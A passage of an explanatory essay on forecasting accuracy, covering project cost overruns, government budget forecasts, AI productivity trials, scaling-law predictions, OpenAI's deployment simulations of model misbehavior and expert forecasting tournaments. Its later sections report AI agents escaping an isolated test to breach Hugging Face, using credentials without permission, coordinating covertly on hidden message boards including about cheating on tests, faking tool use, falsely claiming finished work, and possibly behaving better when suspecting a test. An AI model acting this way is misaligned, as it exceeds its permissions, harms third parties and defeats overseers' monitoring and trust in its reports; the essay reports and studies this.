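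The critics are right that the sample is not random, as Flyvbjerg had already conceded in 2002. His team included every project for which it could find reliable data. The team argues that this makes its overruns too low, since well-managed projects keep better records and managers of bad projects may hide theirs. That is plausible, but the overruns could also be too high if auditors and journalists uncover the costs of notorious failures. The critics can't easily check, because many of the sources insisted on confidentiality.

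The critics have a stronger case against the claim that estimators lied. An overrun shows that the estimate was too low, but not what the estimator believed. Honest optimism can also produce errors that nearly all go in one direction, as it did among the thesis students. By 2018, Flyvbjerg and his coauthors described the root cause more broadly as behavioral bias, in an account that covers both deliberate and unintended underestimation.

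### Two estimates for the same weapon

The Pentagon provides a more direct comparison because the military service that wants a weapon and cost analysts outside that service both estimate its cost at the same time. In *The Accuracy of Independent Estimates of the Procurement Costs of Major Systems*, McNicol, Tyson and colleagues (2005) looked for both estimates for 63 programs that entered full development between 1985 and 1998, and found usable records for 25. They called an estimate acceptable if the final cost, adjusted for inflation and for changes in the order, came within 25% of it.

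Like the observers in the student experiment, the independent analysts were usually more pessimistic. Their estimate was lower than the service's for only four of the 25 programs, and never by more than two percentage points. For 17 programs the two estimates were within 10% of each other, so the researchers gave both the same grade. They rated both estimates acceptable for 14 of these programs, though four of the 14 had overrun by more than 25%, which the researchers blamed on something other than the estimates.

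The other eight programs are more informative, because the independent estimate was more than 10% higher than the service's.

| Estimate | Too low | Acceptable | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military service | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Independent analysts | 2 | 4 | 2 |

The independent analysts got much better grades, but all four of their acceptable grades came from programs that McNicol and colleagues graded by judgment because they could not score them with cost data. The Pentagon had canceled one of these programs and restructured another, and the other two used untested kinds of contract. On the four programs with usable figures, the independent estimate and the service's estimate were each closer twice. The study therefore supports the claim that services tend to estimate too low, but it is weak evidence that independent analysts are more accurate.

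The Pentagon based its funding entirely on the independent estimate for only one of the 25 programs. That estimate was nearly double the service's, and the program still went over it by 20% to 25%. The researchers found no sign that managers had used spare money to add features, though services sometimes object that a higher budget is self-fulfilling because managers will spend whatever they have.

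Average cost growth fell from 30% to 16% after the Pentagon introduced independent estimates in the early 1970s. The share of programs with growth of at least 30% also fell, from 40% to 20%, but it was back up to 38% for programs approved between 1993 and 1997. The independent analysts were still at work in those years, but the Pentagon was enforcing realistic budgets less strictly, which left officials freer to ignore the analysts' estimates.

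Congress strengthened the system in 2009 by creating the Office of Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, whose duties include independent estimates for major programs, according to RAND (2018). The White House claimed that the office had cut median cost growth from 27% to 3% (Congressional Research Service, 2024). It made this claim while defending the office against a proposal in the House of Representatives, and a before-and-after comparison can't show that the office caused the change. Median cost growth can also be low even when a few programs have enormous overruns. In an earlier set of 138 weapons programs described by McNicol and colleagues, 40 overran by at least 25% and accounted for more than three-quarters of the total cost growth.

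Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), has attributed low estimates to both honest error and the pursuit of funding. In a 2008 report, GAO blamed a lack of knowledge, optimistic assumptions about technology, and competition between programs for money. In testimony the same year, GAO told Congress that the military services promise too much and underestimate costs "to capture the funding" they need. Both explanations can apply to the same program. For example, an engineer may sincerely expect a new radar to work the first time, while a general who doubts it may choose not to question the estimate.

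### Government budget forecasts

Governments also forecast their own finances. They know their plans better than outsiders do, but an optimistic forecast lets them avoid raising taxes or cutting spending. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts with results in 33 countries, most of them European. The table shows how overoptimistic the average forecast was.

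| Forecast horizon | Budget balance, share of national output (GDP) | Economic growth, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 0.2% | 0.4 |
| Two years | 0.8% | 1.1 |
| Three years | 1.5% | 1.8 |

The distant future is harder to predict, but that alone would produce errors in both directions that mostly cancelled out in an average, and these errors did not. At the three-year horizon, each percentage point by which growth fell short of the forecast worsened the budget by about half a percent of GDP, so optimism about growth would account for roughly 0.9 of the 1.5 points. The American and British governments repeatedly predicted that their deficits would disappear within three years.

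Independent forecasters have often predicted the economy better than governments. Frankel cites a study from 2000 which found that the White House forecast growth, inflation and unemployment less accurately than the Congressional Budget Office and the Federal Reserve. Another study found that Japan's official growth forecasts 16 months ahead were 0.7 percentage points too high, and significantly less accurate than private ones. But official forecasts aren't necessarily worse. Studies of American forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s mostly found the government unbiased and as accurate as the private sector.

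According to *On the performance of US fiscal forecasts* (2020), the Congressional Budget Office's forecast errors between 1984 and 2016 averaged close to zero, especially for spending. This shows little bias, but individual forecasts could still have been far off, because large errors in opposite directions cancel out.

Some of the official optimism looks deliberate. Countries that use the euro are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP. Frankel and Schreger (2016), in *Bias in Official Fiscal Forecasts*, found that from 1999 to 2007 these governments avoided forecasting deficits above that limit, although many of the forecasts proved wrong. Private forecasters did not avoid such forecasts. Sincere optimism would make all the deficit forecasts somewhat too low, but it wouldn't make them stop right at the limit that governments get into trouble for exceeding.

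Incentives can also make insiders too pessimistic. Canada's government overestimated its deficits from 1994 to 2004, perhaps because it had promised a balanced budget and wanted to be sure of keeping the promise.

*How Accurate Are Private Sector Fiscal Forecasts* examined nine advanced economies from 1993 to 2013 and found that private forecasts of the budget balance were also typically too favorable. These forecasters had no budget of their own to defend, so they may have been sincerely optimistic or relied on the governments' figures. Either way, the gap between official and private forecasts is a better measure of strategic bias than the official error alone. Frankel and Schreger found that when a government was unusually optimistic compared with private forecasters, its forecast was more likely to prove too optimistic.

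A reference class can help people who want an accurate forecast but are too optimistic. It is less useful against a minister or promoter who wants a low estimate and can choose past projects that produce one. Taking the forecast away from those who benefit from it is more reliable. In 2000, Chile set up budget institutions that insulate its official forecasts from politicians, and Frankel found no optimistic bias in those forecasts, even during booms.

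### Software developers and AI tools

In a 2025 experiment with experienced programmers, insiders and outsiders made the same mistake, which is unusual. Becker, Rush and colleagues ran the experiment for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The 16 developers worked on large software projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each task. When allowed AI, most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

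The researchers also described the experiment in detail to 34 economists and 54 machine learning specialists, some from leading AI companies, and paid them for accurate forecasts. Unlike AI executives making public predictions, these forecasters had no audience to impress.

| | Change in completion time with AI | Time for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
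| Machine learning specialists' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterward | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | +19% | 71 minutes |

The developers were closer, but they still missed by 43 percentage points, while the outside experts missed by 57 or 58. The result is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39% slower, but even a 2% slowdown would be far from any of the forecasts.

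As with the thesis students, the developers' forecasts were good for ranking. The correlation between predicted and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. The developers could tell which bugs would be hard to fix but not how AI would affect their speed, and doing the work taught them almost nothing about that effect. A developer sees how long a task took with AI but not how long the same task would have taken without it.

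The outside experts may have based their forecasts on the wrong reference class. Earlier experiments had found speedups of 21% and 56%, but on artificial tasks such as writing a simple web server from scratch. The METR developers worked on projects that they already knew well and that averaged more than a million lines of code. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent about 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its output. The developers' optimism probably contributed to the slowdown too. They were free to work without the AI whenever that would be faster, but people who expect a tool to save time will keep using it.

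Becker and colleagues warned that their result might not apply to other programmers or to later AI systems. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR's estimate for the original group thus moved from a slowdown to a speedup, although *Vibe Coding*, a review published in August 2026, says that the follow-up left it essentially unchanged.

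METR considers the new figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the benefit. Many developers refused to take part because they no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Others ran several AI agents at once and had trouble saying how long any one task had taken.

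The original forecasts were about the tools of early 2025, so they were still wrong despite the follow-up. But the follow-up limits what the first trial can show about developers' judgment today. A forecast of a 24% saving was badly wrong in the spring of 2025, but may have been about right, or even too cautious, by the end of the year.

Developers who judge their own speed correctly can still misjudge their team's. *Vibe Coding* reports data from the software analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still getting more done with AI, but the time colleagues spent reviewing code and the number of bugs per developer had grown several times faster than those gains. A developer who finishes a task in half the time may predict an early release without counting the hours colleagues will spend checking the work.

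## Can AI developers predict what their own next model will do?

The programmers in METR's trial knew their own projects well but had not built the AI they were using. The companies that build AI know much more about it, and they have good reason to forecast a model's abilities because they commit to paying for its training before they can see the result. Developers can predict a model's average error on text very accurately, but they predict its scores on particular tasks less reliably. They can often predict how frequently it will misbehave in ordinary use to within a factor of two, though they are occasionally far off. Outsiders with public data can make similar forecasts, usually with larger errors. Neither developers nor outsiders seem to have forecast that models from several companies would reach outside networks during internal tests in 2026.

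### Extrapolating from small models

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its "loss" is its average error at doing so. Loss falls fairly smoothly as developers use more computing power, or compute, for training. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that decline, usually of the form

*L*(*C*) = *E* + *A* × *C*^(−*α*)

*L* is the loss and *C* is the compute. *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and *A* and *α* determine how large the rest is and how quickly it shrinks. A developer trains several small models, fits *E*, *A* and *α* to their losses, and then puts the large model's planned compute into the formula.

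Suppose that small models trained with 1, 10 and 100 units of compute have losses of 3.00, 2.60 and 2.28. These losses fit a formula with a floor of 1.00 plus a remainder that shrinks by 20% with each tenfold increase in compute, from 2.00 to 1.60 to 1.28. For a model trained with 100,000 units, the formula predicts a loss of 1.00 + 2.00 × 0.8⁵, or about 1.66. But small errors grow when a forecaster extrapolates this far. If the third loss were 2.30 instead of 2.28, the fitted floor would be 1.40 and the predicted loss would be 1.78. Developers therefore need careful measurements from more than three small models.

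OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a set of its own computer code by fitting a curve to smaller models, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The company chose to predict loss because it is less noisy than other measures.

The company also predicted how GPT-4 would do on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. It registered these forecasts before training finished and used only information available before training began. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The company predicted the average logarithm of the success rate. On that scale, a rise from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as a rise from 10% to 100%, so progress is visible even while models fail nearly every time. The prediction was very accurate for the third-easiest group, which the report plots.

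This method works only if small models sometimes succeed. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the forecaster can't extrapolate for problems that every small model fails, which are often the ones people most want to know about.

The same report shows a task, Hindsight Neglect, on which extending the trend would have given the wrong prediction. Larger models had done worse than smaller ones, but GPT-4 reversed the trend. The model has to answer whether a bet was worth taking. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), it first gets examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, then a bet whose result doesn't match its odds. For instance, a bettor has a 90% chance of winning $5 and a 10% chance of losing $100, and wins. The bet loses $5.50 on average, so the right answer is that it was not worth taking.

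### From loss to test scores

Companies and their customers care about what a model can do, and loss is only an indirect guide to that. On a multiple-choice test, for example, a model that gives the correct answer a probability of 40% will choose it if the three wrong answers get 20% each, but not if one of them gets 45%. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of each wrong answer will change, as well as that of the correct one. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identified this as the reason such scores had been so hard to predict.

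*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalyzed existing data on attempts to predict task scores from loss. After a suitable transformation, the scores closely followed a linear trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could completely alter the trend.

*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) later reported a more encouraging result. It fitted benchmark accuracy directly to training compute, without using loss as an intermediate step, and accuracy on several popular benchmarks followed the fitted curves. The two results are compatible, because a team that trains all its models in the same way should get smoother curves than one that pools data from different experiments. Developers have this advantage because they can hold everything constant except size.

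### Forecasting reinforcement learning

Developers now put much of their effort into a later stage of training called reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and the training process rewards successful attempts. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) found that an S-shaped curve predicted the results of this stage more stably than a power law did. The curve has the form

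*R*(*C*) = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*ₘ/*C*)^*B*)

*R* is the share of problems solved, *R*₀ is the share at the start, and *A* is the ceiling that *R* approaches. *C*ₘ is the compute at which *R* is halfway between *R*₀ and *A*, and *B* sets how steep the curve is. The researchers got better fits by ignoring roughly the first 1,500 GPU hours (one GPU hour is one AI chip running for an hour). They tested the forecasts on the same kind of problems used in training, which is easier than predicting how well a model will do on a new kind of work.

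The difficulty is knowing which curve to use. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (against the logarithm of compute) to the same training runs. Both fitted the data well, but which one better predicted later scores varied by run and benchmark.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. It compares a straight line that rises 8.3 points with each doubling of compute to an S-curve with a start of 20%, a ceiling of 70%, a midpoint at 10,000 GPU hours and *B* = 1.

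| GPU hours | S-curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 36.7% | 36.7% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 45.0% |
| 20,000 | 53.3% | 53.3% |
| 40,000 | 60.0% | 61.7% |
| 160,000 | 67.1% | 78.3% |

A developer who stopped at 20,000 hours could not tell the two apart. They differ by less than two points at 40,000 hours, which noise could easily hide, and by 11 points at 160,000.

The choice of training problems also affects how fast a model improves. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, a run that trained on both mathematics and code improved faster on all five benchmarks than the run it was compared with. On one mathematics contest, the fitted slope was 9.52 points instead of 5.66. An outsider who knew how much compute a company had used, but not what it had trained the model on, could have misjudged the slope by that much. The average of the five benchmarks was also smoother than some of the individual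 scores, so a developer may predict general improvement correctly and still be wrong about a particular skill.

### What outsiders can do with public data

Outsiders can fit curves too, if developers publish enough data. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a small neural network on public copies of open models saved at different points in training. Given a model's scores and losses so far, the network predicts its later scores. Its average error on 66 tasks was 1.99 percentage points, compared with 3.56 for a standard S-shaped scaling law. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

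An outsider can forecast that kind of target about as well as anyone. But the method needs a record of the model's training so far, which companies rarely publish for their leading commercial models. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes another approach that estimates a general level of ability from the benchmark scores of many public models. That approach works only on benchmarks where a broad range of models already get meaningful scores. The same paper notes that models with nearly identical loss can differ substantially on tasks, so even a leaked loss figure would not let an outsider reliably predict a model's task performance.

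Outsiders forecasting the performance of unreleased commercial models mostly extrapolate from past benchmark scores. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compared a year-ahead survey of outside forecasters with the results at the end of 2025. On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the median forecast was off by an average of 10 percentage points. That is five times the error of the neural network above, but the forecasters had a harder task because they were predicting models that did not exist yet, from companies whose plans they did not know.

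When the survey opened, the best public score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 2%. OpenAI's o3 then scored 24%. Anyone at OpenAI who had seen that result before it was announced could have based their forecast on it, while outsiders only had the 2% score. Developers also know how much compute and what data the next model will get, and roughly when it will come out, because they make those decisions, while outsiders have to forecast all of this before they can forecast the score.

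A developer's advantage over outside forecasters is largest for its next model and shrinks for forecasts further ahead. Its research plans for three years from now are guesses, and by then a competitor may set the record with work the developer sees only from outside.

### How often will a new model misbehave?

A model that scores well can still lie to users or produce content that its developer forbids. Developers usually test for this before release with difficult prompts, but these tests don't measure how often the model will misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI has tried to forecast that rate and then check the forecast, which gives the best evidence so far on whether developers can predict their models' behavior.

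*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes a method called deployment simulation. The researchers took recent ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. An automated grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The rate in the simulation was the forecast, and after release the researchers ran the same checks on real conversations.

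OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) measures error by comparing the forecast rate with the true rate and dividing the larger by the smaller. If the forecast is 15 bad replies per 100,000 and the true figure is 10, the error is 1.5. The paper reports a median error of 1.5 across several releases.

The strictest test was of GPT-5.4. The researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the actual rates, but they used a method they had changed after the model's release, so the forecasts were not strictly made in advance. The table shows how often the simulation came closer to the actual rates than two simpler methods. One assumed that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The other estimated rates from OpenAI's standard test, which uses real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and covers only nine of the categories.

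| Change in the actual rate | Simulation beat "no change" | Simulation beat the standard test |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5-fold | 8 of 11 | 4 of 4 |
| Less than 1.5-fold | 3 of 9 | 2 of 5 |
| All categories | 11 of 20 | 6 of 9 |

The simulation seems to be better than the standard test. Overall, it was no better than assuming that nothing would change, although OpenAI had predicted that it would do better. Williams and colleagues stress the top row because large changes matter most for deciding whether to release a model. But nobody knows beforehand which rates will change. Selecting the rates that did change is also unfair to the "no change" forecast, which must be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 on each one.

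The simulation was more useful for predicting whether a rate would rise or fall, which a forecast of "no change" cannot do. It got the direction right for 84% of the rates that changed at least 1.5-fold. In the 13 cases that the standard test also covered, the simulation was right 12 times and the standard test 7 times.

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real product. When the researchers removed those differences from the calculation, the largest remaining error was about 2.5-fold. That suggests better engineering could prevent many of the worst errors, but a company deciding on a release can't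 tell in advance which of its forecasts are this inaccurate.

These forecasts can also change what they predict, as a published warning of an attack can. OpenAI says it has already used the simulations to decide on fixes and releases.

### The same forecasts from public conversations

To measure how much the private conversations had helped, the OpenAI researchers also repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to share them. The models and the grader were the same, so the comparison isolates the value of private data better than the studies of intelligence analysts or central bankers do.

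Forecasts based on recent private conversations were off by an average factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for those based on WildChat, a statistically significant difference. Although the public WildChat data were two to three years old, forecasts based on them still correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less about 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that WildChat forecasts were reasonably accurate for ordinary conversation. Errors were far larger in six categories related to agents, meaning models that carry out tasks with tools. One such category was falsely claiming to have finished work. Few people used AI that way when WildChat's volunteers were chatting. About 95% of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the actual rate, which is accurate enough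 to tell common problems from rare ones but not to predict whether a problem will become twice as common.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either, so the researchers also hid it from the grader. For the categories involving deception and similar faults, the average error rose from 2.5-fold to 3.1-fold, a difference that could be due to chance. But Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for concealed uncertainty. This makes sense, since a grader who sees only a confident answer can't tell that the model had doubts.

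The experiment probably understates the gap between real insiders and outsiders, because OpenAI's staff made both sets of forecasts, using graders they had developed for their own products. An outside group would also need access to the model before its release and the company's figures afterward to check its forecasts.

### Forecasts that are hard to check

OpenAI now publishes such forecasts in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. It included estimated rates for GPT-5.5, based on conversations with GPT-5.4. But in the card for the next model, GPT-5.6, it wrote that it had changed the simulation too much to compare those estimates fairly with what happened. It promised to make later forecasts easier to check.

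The GPT-5.6 card also contains a forecast that did come true, at least in part. OpenAI simulated how its employees would use GPT-5.6 Sol for coding, and predicted that it would take seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data or getting around security controls, more often than GPT-5.5 had. When OpenAI monitored real internal use, it found increases of a similar size. This isn't a clean test, because some of the simulated tasks came from employees' use of an earlier version of the same model. The card's text gives no numbers for either increase, so readers have to take the company's word that they were similar.

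For the following model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) forecast a large improvement. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehavior, 53% fewer than the 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol. A gap that large is very unlikely to be luck, but Astra may have behaved better because it recognized the simulation. Its reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model showed such signs, the reduction was 57%, so expressed suspicion does not explain the improvement, although the models may also have had suspicions they did not express.

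Neither model received a flag at the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. Zero cases in 54,218 tasks is reassuring, but the true rate may not be zero. If the tasks are independent, a rate as high as 1 in 18,000 would still produce no cases in a sample this size about 5% of the time. At that rate, a million tasks would produce about 55 cases.

### When will a model become dangerous?

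Companies also have to judge when a model's abilities will require stronger protections. OpenAI's framework sets risk levels in areas such as cybersecurity, and stricter rules apply to models that reach a higher level.

Outside forecasters in the survey reviewed by Epoch AI estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its risk levels during 2025. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for a model's ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three levels rose. The average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying 50%, though three questions are far too few to judge skill. On weapons, the forecasters underestimated how much models could help people without advanced training.

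These questions were partly about OpenAI's decisions. The company assesses its own models, and some forecasters thought it would be reluctant to report higher risks. The survey also had a question about persuasion, which nobody could score because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025. An employee involved in revising the framework would have had an advantage on all four questions, even without knowing more about AI.

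OpenAI's own warning about Astra came late. Soon after a security incident that became public in July 2026, the company determined that the model might reach "Critical", the highest level in cybersecurity, according to Astra's system card. OpenAI released the model on 3 September and confirmed that Astra had reached that level. The warning was correct and gave the company time to add protections, but "might" is too vague to score. A forecast made a few weeks before release, when staff could already test the model, is also much easier than one made before training.

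### The incidents of 2026

In that security incident, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' usual safeguards and was testing their hacking skills in an environment that was supposed to be isolated, but they got out. OpenAI called the event unprecedented, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had reached outside networks during internal tests. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* describes these incidents as apparently smaller.

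OpenAI had private information that pointed to the danger. In late May, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from the test environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff decided the test did not need to stop. As with the CIA's warnings from Saigon before the Tet offensive, some insiders had the evidence, but the organization did not turn it into a forecast that changed its actions.

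Deployment simulation, which replays ordinary work one reply at a time, was not designed to predict an event like the Hugging Face attack. The attack came from an unusual test and depended on agents communicating with one another, which a simulation of separate replies leaves out. OpenAI also says the method can't measure misbehavior rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The GPT-5.6 card did identify one contributing factor, describing GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, as too persistent in pursuing a goal and sometimes willing to use credentials without permission.

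No outsider seems to have published a dated forecast of the incident either. Barry (2026) argues in *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* that expert assessments and cybersecurity benchmarks had already implied that leading models could carry out such an attack. He wrote this after the incident, and his argument is about what the models could do. A forecaster would also have had to predict that a company would run such models with weak containment and that the models would attack a target nobody had given them. The company's staff were better placed than outsiders to judge the containment.

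Even a skilled outsider who knew the outline of the attack misjudged its details. Ajeya Cotra, who came third among the 421 people in the 2025 survey, later helped investigate the attack for two nonprofit research groups. Cotra (2026) writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately, or several that came from a single agent. She and her colleagues found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had been communicating, and that 700 of them had taken part in the attack.

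Some of the evidence was public all along. OpenAI's agents had started another message board in May on an obscure German wiki, where they left roughly 18,000 messages, some about ways to cheat on tests. CBS News reports that researchers did not find the messages until well after the attack.

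## How well have outside forecasters and AI researchers predicted AI progress?

Most outside forecasters have expected slower AI progress than occurred, even though the progress of the whole field should be easier for them to predict than one company's next model, which depends more on that company's secrets. Superforecasters, the generalists with the best records in geopolitical tournaments, made some of the largest errors in 2022. AI specialists did better but were also too cautious. In a survey about 2025, people who follow AI closely predicted most AI test scores fairly well but expected leading AI companies to reach only about half the revenue they did.

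### Forecasts from 2022

Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. In it, 169 superforecasters and specialists in threats such as AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions, with rewards for accurate forecasts and for persuasive arguments. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

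The table shows the probability each group gave to what actually happened on four AI questions, according to the institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
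| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise. The superforecasters' median date for a gold medal was 2035 and the experts' was 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' probability of 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6% has a score of 0.84, where 1 is the worst possible.

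The experts gave each of the four results between two and four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the results were independent, multiplying those ratios would favor the experts by about 65 to 1. But all four probably depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Both groups also made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT, which led many people to expect faster progress.

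Over all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The climate questions help explain why the experts' lead on AI did not extend further. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters had expected $4.50 and the experts $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Their lead on AI may therefore partly reflect a general tendency among specialists to expect a lot of progress in their own field.

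Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored at about the 3rd percentile of the participants. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule, and there was only weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule. Many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, and both rules do well on such questions.

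### What AI enthusiasts expected of 2025

The AI Digest, a website about AI trends, ran the survey about 2025 in which Ajeya Cotra came third of 421 people. It recruited respondents mainly through its newsletter and the social network X. According to Epoch AI, 73% said they had professional or academic experience in AI, and most of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform workers at every task by 2030. The respondents were not a typical sample of AI researchers, and they may not all have been outsiders, since some may have worked for AI developers.

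| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
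| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

FrontierMath was easier to forecast for people who answered after OpenAI announced o3's score, because they had to predict a rise from 24% instead of from 2%. On Cybench, some respondents judged the tasks to be hard and did not extend the existing trend. Others wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high hacking scores because these would attract scrutiny.

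The median revenue forecast was too low partly because the survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used an OpenAI number from August 2024. By the end of that year the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth from the survey's figure, and the same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion. The outdated figure therefore accounts for roughly 40% of the error. The rest came from underestimating growth, since revenue rose about 4.8-fold.

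Respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 generally forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate than the others. Cotra had a good result in 2025, but within weeks of publishing new forecasts on 14 January 2026, she wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that those on software engineering already felt much too conservative.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

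The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a larger panel every month since June 2025. Its 339 experts include highly cited AI scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at leading AI companies (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The institute also surveys superforecasters and members of the public. Most of its superforecasters earned the title in the IARPA tournament, and the rest did very well on Good Judgment Open.

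LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports industry staff separately. It surveyed 57 of them, along with 63 computer scientists, 60 economists, 97 policy researchers and 58 superforecasters. The four groups of experts gave similar forecasts, and the differences were rarely statistically significant. This is weak evidence against an insider's advantage, because agreement between the groups does not show how accurate each one was. Many of the questions also concern 2030 or 2040, by which time an employee's knowledge of the next model will be long out of date. Employees who had seen unreleased results may also have felt unable to use them in a survey.

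The table compares the panel's forecasts with results so far. Most of the recent results come from *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) by Benjamin Todd, a panel member. Todd also scores the forecasts of company leaders and other groups.

| Question | Forecast | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Experts: 75% by 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
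| LiveCodeBench Pro, hard section (programming) | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by the end of 2030 | 33% soon after the survey closed on 20 December 2025; 53% by the end of that year, according to Todd |
| Longest software task AI completes 80% of the time, end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours; superforecasters: 3.5; public: 3 | 3 hours 6 minutes by 8 May 2026 |
| Share of work assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
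| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
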